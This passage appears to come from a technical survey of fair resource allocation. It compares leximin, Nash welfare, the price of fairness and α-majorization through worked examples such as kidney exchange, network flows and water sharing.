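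Two measures that agree in one problem may disagree in the next. In Chang and colleagues' second example, pair 1 can take part only in a ring with pairs 2 and 3. Pairs 2 and 3 could instead each join a separate ring with two other pairs, so the hospital can help either three pairs or six. Leximin picks each option half the time, and Nash welfare picks the single ring one fifth of the time. The Gini coefficient now agrees with the sum instead of with leximin. It is 0.143 if the hospital always picks the two separate rings and 0.159 under the leximin lottery, so minimizing it leaves pair 1 with no chance of being helped.

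Chang and colleagues prove that any pair that can join a two-way or three-way exchange can be included in a set of such exchanges with at most three fewer participants than the maximum. In the second example, the difference is exactly three.

Exchange programmes can sometimes be made fairer without reducing the number of transplants. They typically use whichever of several equally good solutions the software returns. Chang and colleagues studied 25 cases based on a US programme's historical data, each with 200 pairs and 10 altruistic donors. A leximin lottery over the largest sets of exchanges gave pairs that the software almost never included about a one-in-five chance of being included. Randomly reordering the software's input before each run did nearly as well.

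### One long flow and many short ones

The previous section's two-link network shows the same conflict, which grows as the network gets longer. With n links of capacity 1, one long flow of data crosses all of them and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow gets y, each short flow can have 1 − y, and the total is

y + n(1 − y) = n − (n − 1)y.

The total is highest, at n, when y = 0, which gives the long flow nothing. Max-min gives every flow 1/2, for a total of (n + 1)/2. With many links, that is little more than half the maximum.

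A planner who wants to do well on both measures can set y = n/(3n − 1). The minimum is then y and the total is 2n²/(3n − 1). Each is 2n/(3n − 1) of its best value, which is 1/2 for the minimum and n for the total. A higher y would increase the minimum but reduce the total, so no other choice raises the smaller of the two fractions. As the number of links grows, the fraction falls towards two thirds.

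For ten links, the allocations compare as follows, with each measure shown as a percentage of its best value:

| Allocation | Long flow | Each short flow | Minimum | Geometric mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash welfare | 0.09 | 0.91 | 18% | 100% | 92% |
| Compromise | 0.34 | 0.66 | 69% | 84% | 69% |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 68% | 55% |

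Here Nash welfare is much closer to the sum than to the minimum, though it is often described as a middle way between them. It leaves the worst-off flow with less than a fifth of what it could have.

### The price of fairness

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) asked how large the loss in total can be. They defined the price of fairness as the fraction of the largest possible total that a planner gives up by choosing a fair allocation. For the ten links, this fraction is 45% under max-min and 8% under Nash welfare, which engineers call proportional fairness.

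Their main theorem assumes that the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded. It also assumes that each person could get the same maximum amount, say 1, if the planner ignored everyone else. With n people, the price is then at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for leximin, and 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare.

To prove the result for leximin, let φ be the largest amount that everyone can have at once. Leximin gives each of the n people at least φ, so its total is at least nφ. The minimax theorem guarantees non-negative weights, summing to 1, for which no feasible allocation has a weighted average above φ. No person's weight can exceed φ, because some feasible allocation gives that person 1.

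In any allocation, the weighted average of people's shortfalls from 1 is at least 1 − φ. Since no weight exceeds φ, the shortfalls themselves add up to at least (1 − φ)/φ. The total people receive is therefore at most n − (1 − φ)/φ, which equals n + 1 − 1/φ. The ratio of nφ to this bound is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

Networks with more long flows reach the bound. With three links, three short flows and two long ones, leximin gives all five flows 1/3 each, for a total of 5/3. Serving only the short flows gives a total of 3, so leximin loses 44% of the achievable total. With a single long flow, the loss is always less than 50%.

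The bound for Nash welfare is exact only when n is a perfect square. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact worst case for every n:

| People | Leximin | Nash welfare, 2011 bound | Nash welfare, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 9 | 64.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

For two people, maximizing Nash welfare loses the largest share of the achievable total when neither person can have more than 1 and 0.732x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The Nash allocation is then about (0.68, 0.50), with a total of 1.18, while the largest achievable total is 1.27, at (1, 0.27).

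Maximizing the total can leave the worst-off person with nothing. Maximizing Nash welfare gives that person a little protection, because each of n people gets at least 1/n of their own maximum, as Bertsimas and colleagues prove. In the ten-link network, which has eleven flows, the long flow gets exactly 1/11.

Both assumptions of the theorem matter. Without convexity, the share of total utility lost to fairness can approach 100%, even with two people. Suppose the planner can either give everything to one person, for utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), or split the resource, for utilities of (0.01, 0.01). Leximin and Nash welfare both choose the split and lose 98% of the total. If the planner may toss a coin to decide who gets everything, the expected utilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the expected total is still 1.

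If people's maximum utilities differ, Bertsimas and colleagues first divide each person's utility by that person's maximum, so their version of leximin compares fractions of what each person could have had. For the farmers, whose maximums are 3, 1 and 1.5, it selects (1.5, 1, 0.75) instead of (1, 1, 1).

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the loss in total utility is greatest when one person's maximum utility is large and everyone else's is very small. Suppose one person can turn a unit of a resource into 100 units of utility, while nine others can each turn it into 1. Nash welfare and the rescaled leximin both give everyone a tenth of the resource, which produces 10.9 units of utility in total, while giving it all to the first person would produce 100.

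These are worst cases, and the typical loss may be much smaller. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies N people who share N indivisible items, or a fixed multiple of N. Each person's value for each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. If very high values are rare enough, the price of max-min fairness tends to zero as N grows.

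To see why, suppose there are N people and N items, and keep only the person-item pairs whose value is at least t. When N is large and each pair has slightly more than a (ln N)/N chance of reaching t, everyone can almost certainly get a different item using only these pairs. For 1,000 people, (ln N)/N is about 0.7%, so if values are uniform between 0 and 1, the worst-off person gets about 0.993 and the loss cannot be much more than 0.6%.

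Convergence can be slower for other distributions. If values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the same formula puts the worst-off of 1,000 people at about 5.0, while the largest possible average is about 7.5. The result also requires that nobody systematically takes more resources to serve than others, so it does not apply to the long flow, which uses as much capacity as all the short flows together.

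### Too many undominated policies

A planner could avoid choosing a measure by using only Lorenz dominance, but this may leave too many options. In the farmers' problem, (3 − 2c, 1, c) is undominated for every c from 0 to 1. Raising c increases the minimum but lowers the total.

The list can be unmanageable even when the options are finite. Lorenz dominance eliminates none of the outcomes in the second planning problem from Perny and colleagues, where each gain for the worse-off person costs the other twice as much. With N + 1 states, these outcomes are

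(x, 3 × 2^N − 2x), for every whole number x from 0 to 2^(N−1) − 1.

With 31 states and only two people, there are more than 500 million undominated outcomes. In problems of this kind, even deciding whether any policy Lorenz-dominates a given outcome is NP-hard.

However, the number of undominated outcomes is a poor guide to how serious the conflict is. Most of the 500 million outcomes differ negligibly from their neighbours. The outcome with the largest x is best for the worse-off person, so it has the best first prefix sum, and its total, which is the second prefix sum, is more than five sixths of the maximum.

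Perny and colleagues note that a rule such as max-min reflects a specific idea of fairness, which a planner can justify only with precise information about preferences. Lorenz dominance requires only a general preference for fair solutions, but it may not lead to a decision. A third option is to look for one policy that comes close to the best value of every canonical measure. The next section formalizes this idea using α-majorization.

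### Reasons for wanting one policy

The most direct objection to optimizing a single measure is that we may not know which measure is right. Goel and Meyerson consider problems with a "poorly characterized objective", and note that engineers and theorists have proposed many, often conflicting, measures of fairness. More data about the network or the patients would not settle which is right. As Goel and colleagues observe, choosing a fair allocation amounts to choosing a welfare function, and people tend to regard that choice as a value judgement.

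A planner may also have to fix the policy before anyone settles the dispute. *Pricing for Fairness* (Cho and Goel, 2005) describes a method for setting data-flow rates that approximates the best value of every canonical function "without any knowledge of U", the welfare function. A network that uses such a method has an approximation guarantee for whichever canonical function its operators later adopt.

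Finally, several parties may judge the same outcome by different standards, and some of them may be able to block it. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of air traffic control. In the year to September 2008, delays added an estimated $10 billion to US passenger airlines' direct operating costs. Researchers had designed schedules that could greatly reduce the total cost, but most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off than under existing practice.

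In the ten-link network, the allocation with the largest total scores zero when judged by its minimum, and the max-min allocation scores 55% when judged by its total. The compromise scores 69% on both measures, so it doesn't ignore either concern.

### What the planner gives up

A planner who is sure that the total is the right measure has no reason to accept 69% of the maximum total. The case for a compromise policy therefore depends on real doubt or disagreement about which measure is right. Even then, the policy with the best guarantee may not do best on average. If the minimum and the total are equally likely to be the right measure for the ten-link network, max-min achieves 77.5% of the best value on average, while the compromise achieves only 69%. Max-min does better on average when the probability that the minimum is right exceeds about 31%, and maximizing the total does better below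 that.

A planner who has such probabilities and is willing to average over them should use them. But it is hard to say what a 31% probability that max-min is the correct theory of fairness would mean. Averaging also does little for a party whose measure is outweighed. If the probability were 30%, for example, the planner would starve the long flow.

Bertsimas and colleagues raise a different objection: leximin and Nash welfare follow from explicit axioms, but there is no similar account of approximately fair allocations, so it is hard to know which fairness properties they have. For example, the average of the leximin, Nash and largest-total allocations achieves at least a third of the best value on each measure, but it may not be Pareto optimal.

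The lack of Pareto optimality is easy to repair. If another allocation gives someone more and nobody less, or Lorenz-dominates the first, the planner can switch to it without reducing any canonical measure. The lack of axioms is more serious, and the compromise violates a standard one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options the planner would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged.

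Suppose a regulator requires the long flow in the ten-link network to get at least 0.2. The compromise already gives it 0.34, but the rule still changes the compromise. It lowers the largest permitted total from 10 to 8.2, so every other permitted total becomes a larger percentage of the maximum. Balancing the two percentages again raises the long flow's share to 0.39, whereas the max-min allocation would not change.

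The compromise depends on other options because success is measured against the best possible value. The Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution is a precedent: it gives two people equal fractions of their individual maximums and violates the same axiom. But someone who can influence which options count as feasible can also influence the compromise.

Goel and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed fraction is a symmetric, concave and increasing function of the allocation, so a planner who maximizes it is still optimizing a single measure. This measure differs from others because it depends on the feasible set and not on the planner's view of how much inequality matters.

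### People with unequal claims

Every canonical measure is symmetric, which Goel and Meyerson interpret as saying that all users are equally important. But often one user has a stronger claim than another, as when one farmer has an older right to the water or one patient needs a kidney more urgently. Bertsimas and colleagues mention Aristotle's principle that people should receive resources in proportion to their existing claims, but they set such cases aside. A policy that is close to optimal for every symmetric measure may be far from optimal for someone who thinks one person should have priority.

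A larger family of measures would not solve this. Suppose n people share one unit, and the family includes a measure for each person that counts only that person's share. The best value of each of these measures is 1, but some person must get 1/n or less, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/n of the best value on all of them. Equal shares are the best allocation under every symmetric measure, so the difficulty comes entirely from dropping symmetry.

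A planner can instead settle people's claims first, by putting required minimums into the constraints and having each entry of the vector measure a person's benefit relative to need. The guarantee then holds for people who disagree about inequality, but not for those who disagree about whose claims are stronger. In the air traffic example, airlines that compare each schedule with what they already have might reject one that is close to optimal under every symmetric measure.

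### Fair chances and unfair outcomes

When the allocation vector lists expected utilities, a policy can be near-optimal under every measure and still produce very unequal results. Babaioff and Grofman (2026), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*, point out that giving all the goods to one person at random is fair in expectation. If two people share 11 identical items, tossing a coin for all of them gives each person 5.5 on average. Tossing a coin for who gets 5 and who gets 6 gives the same average, but the loser gets 5 items instead of none.

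A measure can give different results depending on whether it is applied before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. In the first kidney example, the minimum expected utility is 1/2 under the leximin lottery. But every outcome leaves someone without a transplant, so the expected minimum utility is zero under every lottery. The order doesn't affect the sum of utilities.

*Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of guarantee can differ. In its model, a planner divides one unit among n people who arrive one after another. The planner knows the probability distribution of each person's benefit per unit, but learns the actual value only when that person arrives, and must then decide immediately how much to give them. The paper compares this planner with one who knows all the values in advance.

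If the measure applies to expected utilities, the planner can always achieve at least half of the better-informed planner's value, for every member of the Atkinson family. The policy may differ from one measure to another. If the measure applies to realized utilities, the guarantee depends on inequality aversion r:

- When r is between 0 and 1, some policy achieves at least 19%, however many people there are.
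- When r = 1, dividing the unit equally is optimal, because the product of the utilities is then highest whatever the values turn out to be.
- When r is above 1, the best possible guarantee is exactly 1/n. Equal division achieves this too, so with 100 people no policy can promise more than 1%.

When r is above 1, high utilities for some people cannot make up for a very low utility for another. The planner cannot know, when serving an early arrival, whether a later one will need most of the unit to avoid falling far behind. Good and bad luck average out in expectation.

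One reply is to randomize only among allocations that are each reasonably fair, as in the choice between 5 and 6 items. Babaioff and Grofman survey work on such "best of both worlds" lotteries. For instance, when each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items, a lottery can give everyone an expected value of at least 1/n of their value for all the items, and at least half of their maximin share in every outcome.

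Reducing the variance of what people get is a less reliable remedy. Babaioff and Grofman consider lotteries that give each of n people at least 1/n of their total value in expectation, and choose the one with the smallest sum of variances. When everyone values the items identically, removing any one valued item from an envied person's bundle eliminates the envy in the resulting allocations. When people value items differently, the method can fail even with two people and two items, because it sometimes gives both items to the same person.

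No such lottery can help the four kidney pairs, because each possible set of swaps excludes someone completely. But those who lose one draw may take part in a later one. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, where new pairs arrived every 30 days and unmatched pairs stayed in the pool, fair lotteries could shorten waiting times, although shuffling the pairs before each run worked about as well.

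## How is nearness to every optimum defined and computed?

The compromise allocation in the ten-link network reaches 69% of the best possible minimum and total, and at least 69% of the best value of every other canonical welfare function. A planner can establish this by checking only eleven numbers, one for each flow.

Those numbers are the prefix sums. Recall that P*_k is the largest total that the k worst-off people hold in any feasible allocation. Different values of k may require different allocations. For a number α ≥ 1, a feasible allocation x is α-majorized if

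P_k(x) ≥ P*_k/α for every k.

A 1-majorized allocation is Lorenz-dominant. The smallest α for which an allocation x is α-majorized is the largest of the ratios P*_k/P_k(x), leaving out any k for which P*_k is 0. If x leaves someone with nothing when everyone could have had something, x is not α-majorized for any finite α.

In the network, P*₁ is 1/2. For larger k, P*_k is k − 1, which the planner reaches by giving the long flow nothing. The compromise gives the long flow 0.34 and each short flow 0.66. It achieves 69% of P*₁ and 100% of P*₂, and the percentage then falls steadily to 69% at k = 11, where all the flows are counted. The lowest percentage is therefore 69%, so α is 1.45.

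The idea has several names. Goel and Meyerson call such an allocation "globally α-fair", and Cho and Goel call it "α-majorized". Buchbinder and Naor, in *Fair Online Load Balancing*, note that approximate majorization is equivalent to what other computer scientists call prefix competitiveness.

### Why checking prefix sums is enough

Goel and Meyerson proved that a feasible allocation x is α-majorized if and only if

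U(x) ≥ U(y)/α for every feasible y and every canonical welfare function U.

One direction is immediate because every prefix sum is a canonical function. An allocation within a factor α of the best value of every canonical function is therefore within that factor of every P*_k.

For the other direction, suppose that x is α-majorized and multiply everyone's amount by α. Each prefix sum also grows by the factor α, so P_k(αx) ≥ P*_k ≥ P_k(y) for every k. The vector αx is usually not feasible, but it generalized-Lorenz-dominates every feasible y, and therefore U(αx) ≥ U(y). Now x is a weighted average of αx and the zero vector, with weights 1/α and 1 − 1/α. By concavity,

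U(x) ≥ (1/α)U(αx) + (1 − 1/α)U(0) = U(αx)/α ≥ U(y)/α.

The theorem reduces infinitely many canonical functions to n checks. The factor is also exact, because each prefix sum is itself a canonical function. If x achieves only 69% of some P*_k, it achieves only 69% of the optimum on that function. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the feasible set, so the theorem also holds for indivisible items, as long as no amount is negative.

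### A small problem solved by hand

Three people share 6 units of water. Persons 1 and 2 depend on a pump that can run for 3 hours. It takes 2 hours to deliver a unit to person 1 and 1 hour to deliver a unit to person 2. Person 3 doesn't need the pump. The feasible allocations are the non-negative ones with

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6.

Goel and Meyerson use these constraints as an example with no Lorenz-dominant allocation. The best prefix sums are 1, 3 and 6:

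- If everyone has at least m, the pump runs for at least 3m hours, so m is at most 1. The allocation (1, 1, 4) reaches this.
- The two worst-off people hold at most x₁ + x₂, which is at most 3. The allocation (0, 3, 3) reaches this.
- The total is always 6.

The best α is 4/3. Since P₁(x) ≤ x₁ and P₂(x) ≤ x₁ + x₂, we have P₁(x) + P₂(x) ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. An α-majorized allocation has P₁ ≥ 1/α and P₂ ≥ 3/α, so 4/α ≤ 3 and α is at least 4/3. The allocation (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) reaches this bound.

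| Allocation | Prefix sums | Share of the best prefix sums | Smallest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin: (1, 1, 4) | 1, 2, 6 | 100%, 67%, 100% | 1.5 |
| Nash welfare: about (0.82, 1.35, 3.82) | 0.82, 2.18, 6 | 82%, 73%, 100% | 1.38 |
| Best α: (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) | 0.75, 2.25, 6 | 75%, 75%, 100% | 1.33 |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0, 3, 6 | 0%, 100%, 100% | None |

Multiplying the third allocation by 4/3 gives (1, 2, 5), with prefix sums of 1, 3 and 8. This vector dominates every feasible allocation, as the proof requires, but it would take 8 units of water.

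The 75% is a worst case over all canonical measures, and the same allocation scores much higher on many of them. For example, it reaches 99.7% of the best geometric mean. If the planner could choose only between (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 3), without a compromise between them, the best α would be 1.5.

The same calculation works for the problems in earlier sections:

| Problem | Leximin | Nash welfare | Best α |
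|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.25, at (1.4, 1, 0.8) |
| Four kidney pairs | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25, with the ring at probability 0.6 |
| Ten-link network | 1.82 | 5.5 | 1.45, with 0.34 for the long flow |
| Shared pump | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.33, at (0.75, 1.5, 3.75) |

Neither leximin nor Nash welfare reliably produces the allocation nearer to every optimum. An exactly leximin-optimal allocation passes any test of approximate leximin but can still have a large α, because leximin does not account for how much the better-off could have had.

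### Grading an equal division by its total

If an allocation x gives everyone the same amount, and its total is at least 1/α of the largest possible total, then x is α-majorized. This follows because the k worst-off people hold exactly k/n of the total in x and at most k/n of the total in any allocation y.

*Majorized Bayesian Persuasion and Fair Selection* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how useful this can be. An employer always hires the candidate with the highest expected quality, and an intermediary who knows the true qualities decides how much to reveal. A candidate's utility is their quality if hired and 0 otherwise. Suppose one candidate is certain to have quality 2, and each of ten others has quality 1 or 3 with equal probability.

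If the intermediary reveals everything, the employer hires the first candidate only when all the others have quality 1. This happens once in 1,024 cases, so that candidate's expected utility is about 0.002. If the intermediary reveals nothing, all eleven look equally good, and a fair lottery gives each an expected utility of 2/11, or about 0.18. The total is then 2, and no policy can exceed 3, so revealing nothing is 1.5-majorized. For revealing everything, α is at least 93.

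### Which measures the guarantee covers

Ratios need a meaningful zero, so we must measure Nash welfare by the geometric mean rather than the sum of logarithms, although both rank allocations the same way. In the pump problem, the sum of logarithms is about 1.45 at the Nash optimum and 1.44 at the allocation with the best α. If we measure water in units twice as large, the sums become −0.63 and −0.64, and dividing the second by the first would give the worse allocation a score of about 102%. The ratio of the geometric means is 99.7% in any units.

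Cho and Goel give a substitute that covers functions that are not 0 at zero. An allocation x is α-majorized if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y/α) for every feasible y and every symmetric, non-decreasing, concave U. This means x is at least as good as any feasible allocation with everyone's amount divided by α. For the sum of logarithms, x is then within n ln α of the best value, or equivalently, its geometric mean is within a factor α of the best.

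Even among functions that are 0 at zero, the ratio depends on the scale. If everyone's amount falls to a quarter, the sum of square roots falls to a half, while the square of that sum falls to a quarter. Both functions are canonical and rank all allocations identically, and the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 1/α for each. This guarantee does not cover rescalings that are not concave, such as replacing the geometric mean with the product. If three people each get 75% of what they have in the Nash optimum, the geometric mean is 75% of its maximum but the product is only 42%.

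Rescaling can also make a loss look smaller than it is. The tenth root of a canonical function is also canonical, but it turns a score of 75% into 97%. Functions that double when everyone's amount doubles avoid this ambiguity, because a score of 75% on them is equivalent to a 25% cut in everyone's amount. Examples are the sum, the minimum, the geometric mean and the prefix sums.

Banerjee and colleagues require only that the welfare function be symmetric, concave and never negative, and note that these conditions make it non-decreasing. If the function fell when someone's amount rose, concavity would make it keep falling at least as fast as that amount increased further, and it would eventually become negative. The function can also be positive at the zero vector, which only strengthens the inequality in the proof.

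Burdens need a different guarantee. Goel and Meyerson call an allocation α-balanced if, for every k, the k largest burdens add up to at most α times the smallest possible value of that sum. Such an allocation can still have more than α times the minimum cost, because a convex cost function can be arbitrarily steep. For example, a standard formula for the delay at a machine with load x is x/(1 − x), so increasing the load from 0.6 to 0.9, a factor of 1.5, increases the delay from 1.5 to 9, a factor of six. Their theorem for burdens therefore compares C(x/α), the cost after dividing every load by α, with the cost of any other feasible allocation.

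### Computing the best prefix sums and the best α

Sorting is an obstacle to computation, because which people are the k worst-off depends on the allocation. A planner could require every group of k people to hold at least a given amount, but there can be far too many groups to list. Goel and Meyerson avoid this by using the capped sums M_t from the proof of the majorization theorem. If linear constraints describe the feasible set, the following linear program finds P*_k:

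maximize c₁ + ... + c_n − (n − k)t,

subject to x being feasible and, for every person i, c_i ≤ x_i and c_i ≤ t.

The best choice of c_i is the smaller of x_i and t, so the objective equals M_t(x) − (n − k)t. By the formula in that proof, its largest value over t is P_k(x). In the pump problem with k = 2, the allocation (0, 3, 3) with t = 3 gives 0 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Setting t to 2 or 4 gives only 2.

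Once the planner knows every P*_k, one more program finds the best α. It gives each k its own cap t_k and its own capped amounts c_ik:

maximize γ,

subject to x being feasible and, for every k and every person i,

c_1k + ... + c_nk − (n − k)t_k ≥ γP*_k, c_ik ≤ x_i and c_ik ≤ t_k.

The best α is 1/γ, and x is an allocation that achieves it. The calculation takes n + 1 linear programs. For 100 people, the last one has about 10,000 more variables and 20,000 more constraints than the original problem, so it is still manageable. The method extends to other convex sets if we can efficiently find a linear constraint that separates any infeasible vector from the set.

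Finding the best α is harder when burdens are indivisible. For jobs that can each run on only some of the machines, Goel and Meyerson report that it is NP-hard to find the best α or even to get within a factor of 3/2 of it. If the machines are identical, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best α as the planner likes, though its running time grows quickly with the accuracy required.

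Sometimes the linear program is too large to write down. In the hiring problem, 100 candidates with two possible qualities each produce 2^100 combinations, and a policy has to cover all of them. *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* handles the case where the intermediary reveals everything and chooses only how to break ties. Its algorithm samples combinations, estimates each P*_k, and solves one combined program. The resulting utilities are within a small fixed amount δ of the target, rather than a small percentage of it. This guarantee is weak for someone whose utility is close to δ, and the paper notes that a percentage guarantee takes longer to compute when the best total is much larger than the best minimum.

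### How much more capacity would be enough?

In many problems, the constraints are capacities, and each person's amount uses a non-negative quantity of each capacity. The best α is then also the factor by which all capacities would have to grow for a single allocation to reach every best prefix sum P*_k. If x is α-majorized, then αx reaches every best prefix sum and needs at most α times each capacity. Conversely, if some vector reaches every best prefix sum with α times the capacities, dividing it by α gives a feasible α-majorized allocation.

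In the pump problem, the best prefix sums P* are (1, 3, 6), and the differences between successive sums are 1, 2 and 3. We can call (1, 2, 3) the target vector, because its prefix sums are exactly the best ones. It needs 4 hours of pumping and only 3 are available, so α = 4/3. Dividing the target vector by 4/3 gives (0.75, 1.5, 2.25), which uses 4.5 units of water. The remaining 1.5 units can go to person 3.

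Goel and colleagues prove that the entries of the target vector are in increasing order. In an allocation that reaches P*_k, the (k+1)-th poorest person has at least as much as the k-th poorest, so P_(k+1) + P_(k−1) ≥ 2P*_k. The best values P*_(k+1) and P*_(k−1) are at least as large as this allocation's prefix sums, so P*_(k+1) − P*_k ≥ P*_k − P*_(k−1).

In their aqueduct example, the best allocation is the target vector divided by α. The aqueduct carries 1 unit of water to three farmers, who receive a third, two thirds and all of the water sent to them. Each unit received therefore takes 3, 1.5 or 1 units from the aqueduct. The best prefix sums are 2/11, 2/5 and 1, so the target vector is about (0.18, 0.22, 0.60). Delivering it would take 1.47 units, so α is 1.47 and the best allocation is about (0.12, 0.15, 0.41). Goel and colleagues show that dividing the target vector by α also gives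 the best allocation for any number of people with a single budget and different costs per unit. Every prefix sum then falls short of its best value by the same percentage, and they call such a solution "balanced".

With several constraints, another allocation may match the best prefix sums with a smaller increase in supply than the target vector needs. For the farmers with two wells, the target vector is (1, 1, 2). Giving C and B 1 unit each and A 2 units would require the first well to yield 4 units instead of 3, or 4/3 times as much. But (1.75, 1.25, 1) also matches or exceeds every P*_k, and it requires each well to yield only 1.25 times as much.

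Goel and Meyerson use this formulation to find nearly optimal solutions quickly. Their method repeatedly sets a price for each person's unit and finds the cheapest vector that matches every P*_k. That vector gives the smallest target amount to the person with the highest price, the next smallest to the person with the next highest price, and so on. Finding it takes only a sort, even though it must satisfy a condition for every group of people.

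### The fairness ratio

Goel and colleagues turn 1/α into a measure of how fair an allocation is. They define the fairness ratio φ(x) as the lowest score U(x)/U* over all canonical welfare functions U, where U* is the best feasible value of U. By the equivalence theorem,

φ(x) = the smallest of P_k(x)/P*_k over all k.

Dalton had already proposed measuring inequality by comparing actual with attainable welfare, but his ratio depends on the choice of welfare function and ignores limits on redistribution. The fairness ratio covers all canonical functions and accounts for the feasible set.

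In the earlier example, two people share one unit of food and have utilities of √x₁ and half of √x₂. The minimum utility is highest when their utilities are equal, while the total is highest, at about 1.12, when the first person gets four fifths of the food. The two scores are equal when the first person has 1.5 times the second person's utility, which gives utilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Shares of food | Utilities | Minimum | Total | Fairness ratio |
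|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 89% | 89% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 and 0.35 | 79% | 95% | 0.79 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.89 and 0.22 | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

The third row is the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution. All the food would give the first person a utility of 1 or the second person a utility of 0.5, and equal shares give each of them 71% of their maximum. Goel and colleagues show that maximizing the fairness ratio follows the same rule, but with the target vector, here about (0.45, 0.67), in place of each person's own maximum. The worse-off and the better-off person each get 89% of the matching entry. The two rules differ because the fairness ratio refers to positions in the ranking rather than to particular people. For more than two people, the parallel holds only when the solution is balanced.

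The result also depends on what counts as zero. Goel and colleagues vary the example by giving each person one unit of food before the planner divides another. If the planner counts only the gains in utility from the extra unit, the best shares are 0.47 and 0.53, with a ratio of 0.80. They regard this more even split as appropriate for well-fed people, whose marginal utilities differ less. But if the planner counts final utilities, the best shares are about 0.26 and 0.74, which is less even than in the original problem. So the shift towards equal shares comes from measuring gains, not just from the people being well fed.

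The fairness ratio is a single number, so it can rank allocations whose prefix sums cross, but it also produces ties that are hard to defend. In the pump problem, (0, 3, 3) and (0, 0, 6) both score 0, although the first dominates the second.

Several allocations can also tie for the highest ratio. Goel and colleagues state that maximizing the ratio always produces a Lorenz-undominated allocation, but one of their own examples contradicts this. Four people receive amounts satisfying 2x₁ + x₄ = 3 and x₂ + x₃ = 2, and the highest possible ratio is 5/6. Both (5/6, 1, 1, 4/3) and (5/6, 5/6, 7/6, 4/3) achieve it, yet a progressive transfer from the third person to the second turns the latter into the former. A planner who wants an undominated allocation can break ties by choosing the one with the largest sum of prefix sums.

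### Approximating every position separately

There is also a stricter standard, which compares individual positions instead of prefix sums. An allocation x is within a factor γ of the best in every position if

x(k) ≥ y(k)/γ for every k and every feasible y.

The worst-off person must have at least 1/γ of what the worst-off person has in any other allocation, and the same must hold for the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. Computer scientists call this coordinate-wise approximation. The idea comes from *Fairness in routing and load balancing*, in which Kleinberg, Rabani and Tardos (2001) looked for network paths that make the bandwidth allocation as close as possible to max-min fair. Kumar and Kleinberg (2006) applied it to facility location, scheduling and bandwidth in *Fairness Measures for Resource Allocation*. They call it a "very strong" guarantee and stress that a good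 approximation of this kind need not exist.

If x meets this standard with factor γ, adding up the inequalities for the first k positions shows that x is also γ-majorized, but the converse fails. In the pump problem, the most that the worst-off, middle and best-off person can have is 1, 3 and 6 units, each in a different allocation. These add up to 10, and only 6 units are available, so γ is at least 10/6, or 5/3. The allocation (0.6, 1.8, 3.6) achieves this. The allocation with the best α, (0.75, 1.5, 3.75), has γ = 2, because the middle person has half of the possible 3 units.

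The stricter standard corresponds to rank dominance as α-majorization corresponds to generalized Lorenz dominance. It guarantees that γx is at least as good as every feasible y under any symmetric, non-decreasing welfare function, concave or not. These functions include measures unrelated to equality, such as the amount held by the best-off person.

This makes coordinate-wise approximation a questionable standard of fairness. Suppose two people divide one unit. Equal shares are best under every canonical measure, so α is 1, but one person could have had the whole unit, so γ is 2. The allocation (1/3, 2/3) has a better γ of 3/2, although it is less equal. With 100 people, the best possible γ is still about 5.2, and the allocation that achieves it gives the best-off person about 19% of the unit and the worst-off about 0.2%, when everyone could have 1%.

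The two standards also lead to different guarantees in larger networks. In *Improved Bounds for Online Routing and Packing Via a Primal-Dual Approach*, Buchbinder and Naor show that the best guarantee for prefix sums depends on the size of the network, while the best guarantee for every position depends on how far demand exceeds capacity. When many more users compete for the same links, the guarantee for every position gets worse, but a planner can still offer a good guarantee for prefix sums.

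## How near can one policy get?

In each small problem of the previous section, one allocation reached more than two thirds of every best prefix sum. In larger problems, the best achievable fraction can be much lower. If the amounts are benefits and the feasible set is convex, the best α never exceeds the number of people and is usually far smaller. If the amounts are burdens, the argument that keeps α small fails.

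### Averaging the best allocations

For each k from 1 to n, take a feasible allocation that reaches the best prefix sum P*_k, and average these n allocations. The average is feasible because the set is convex. Prefix sums are concave, so the average's k-th prefix sum is at least the mean of the k-th prefix sums of the n allocations. One of those n sums equals P*_k and none is negative, so the mean is at least P*_k/n. Goel and Meyerson conclude that every convex set of non-negative allocations contains an n-majorized one.

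Most of the n allocations are unnecessary. Let A_k = P*_k/k be the largest average amount that the k worst-off people can have. A_k never falls as k increases, because each person added to the group has at least as much as those already in it. We can therefore select a few allocations as follows:

1. Select the max-min allocation, which reaches P*_1.
2. Increase k until A_k is more than twice its value at the last selection, and select an allocation that reaches P*_k.
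3. Repeat the second step until k passes n.

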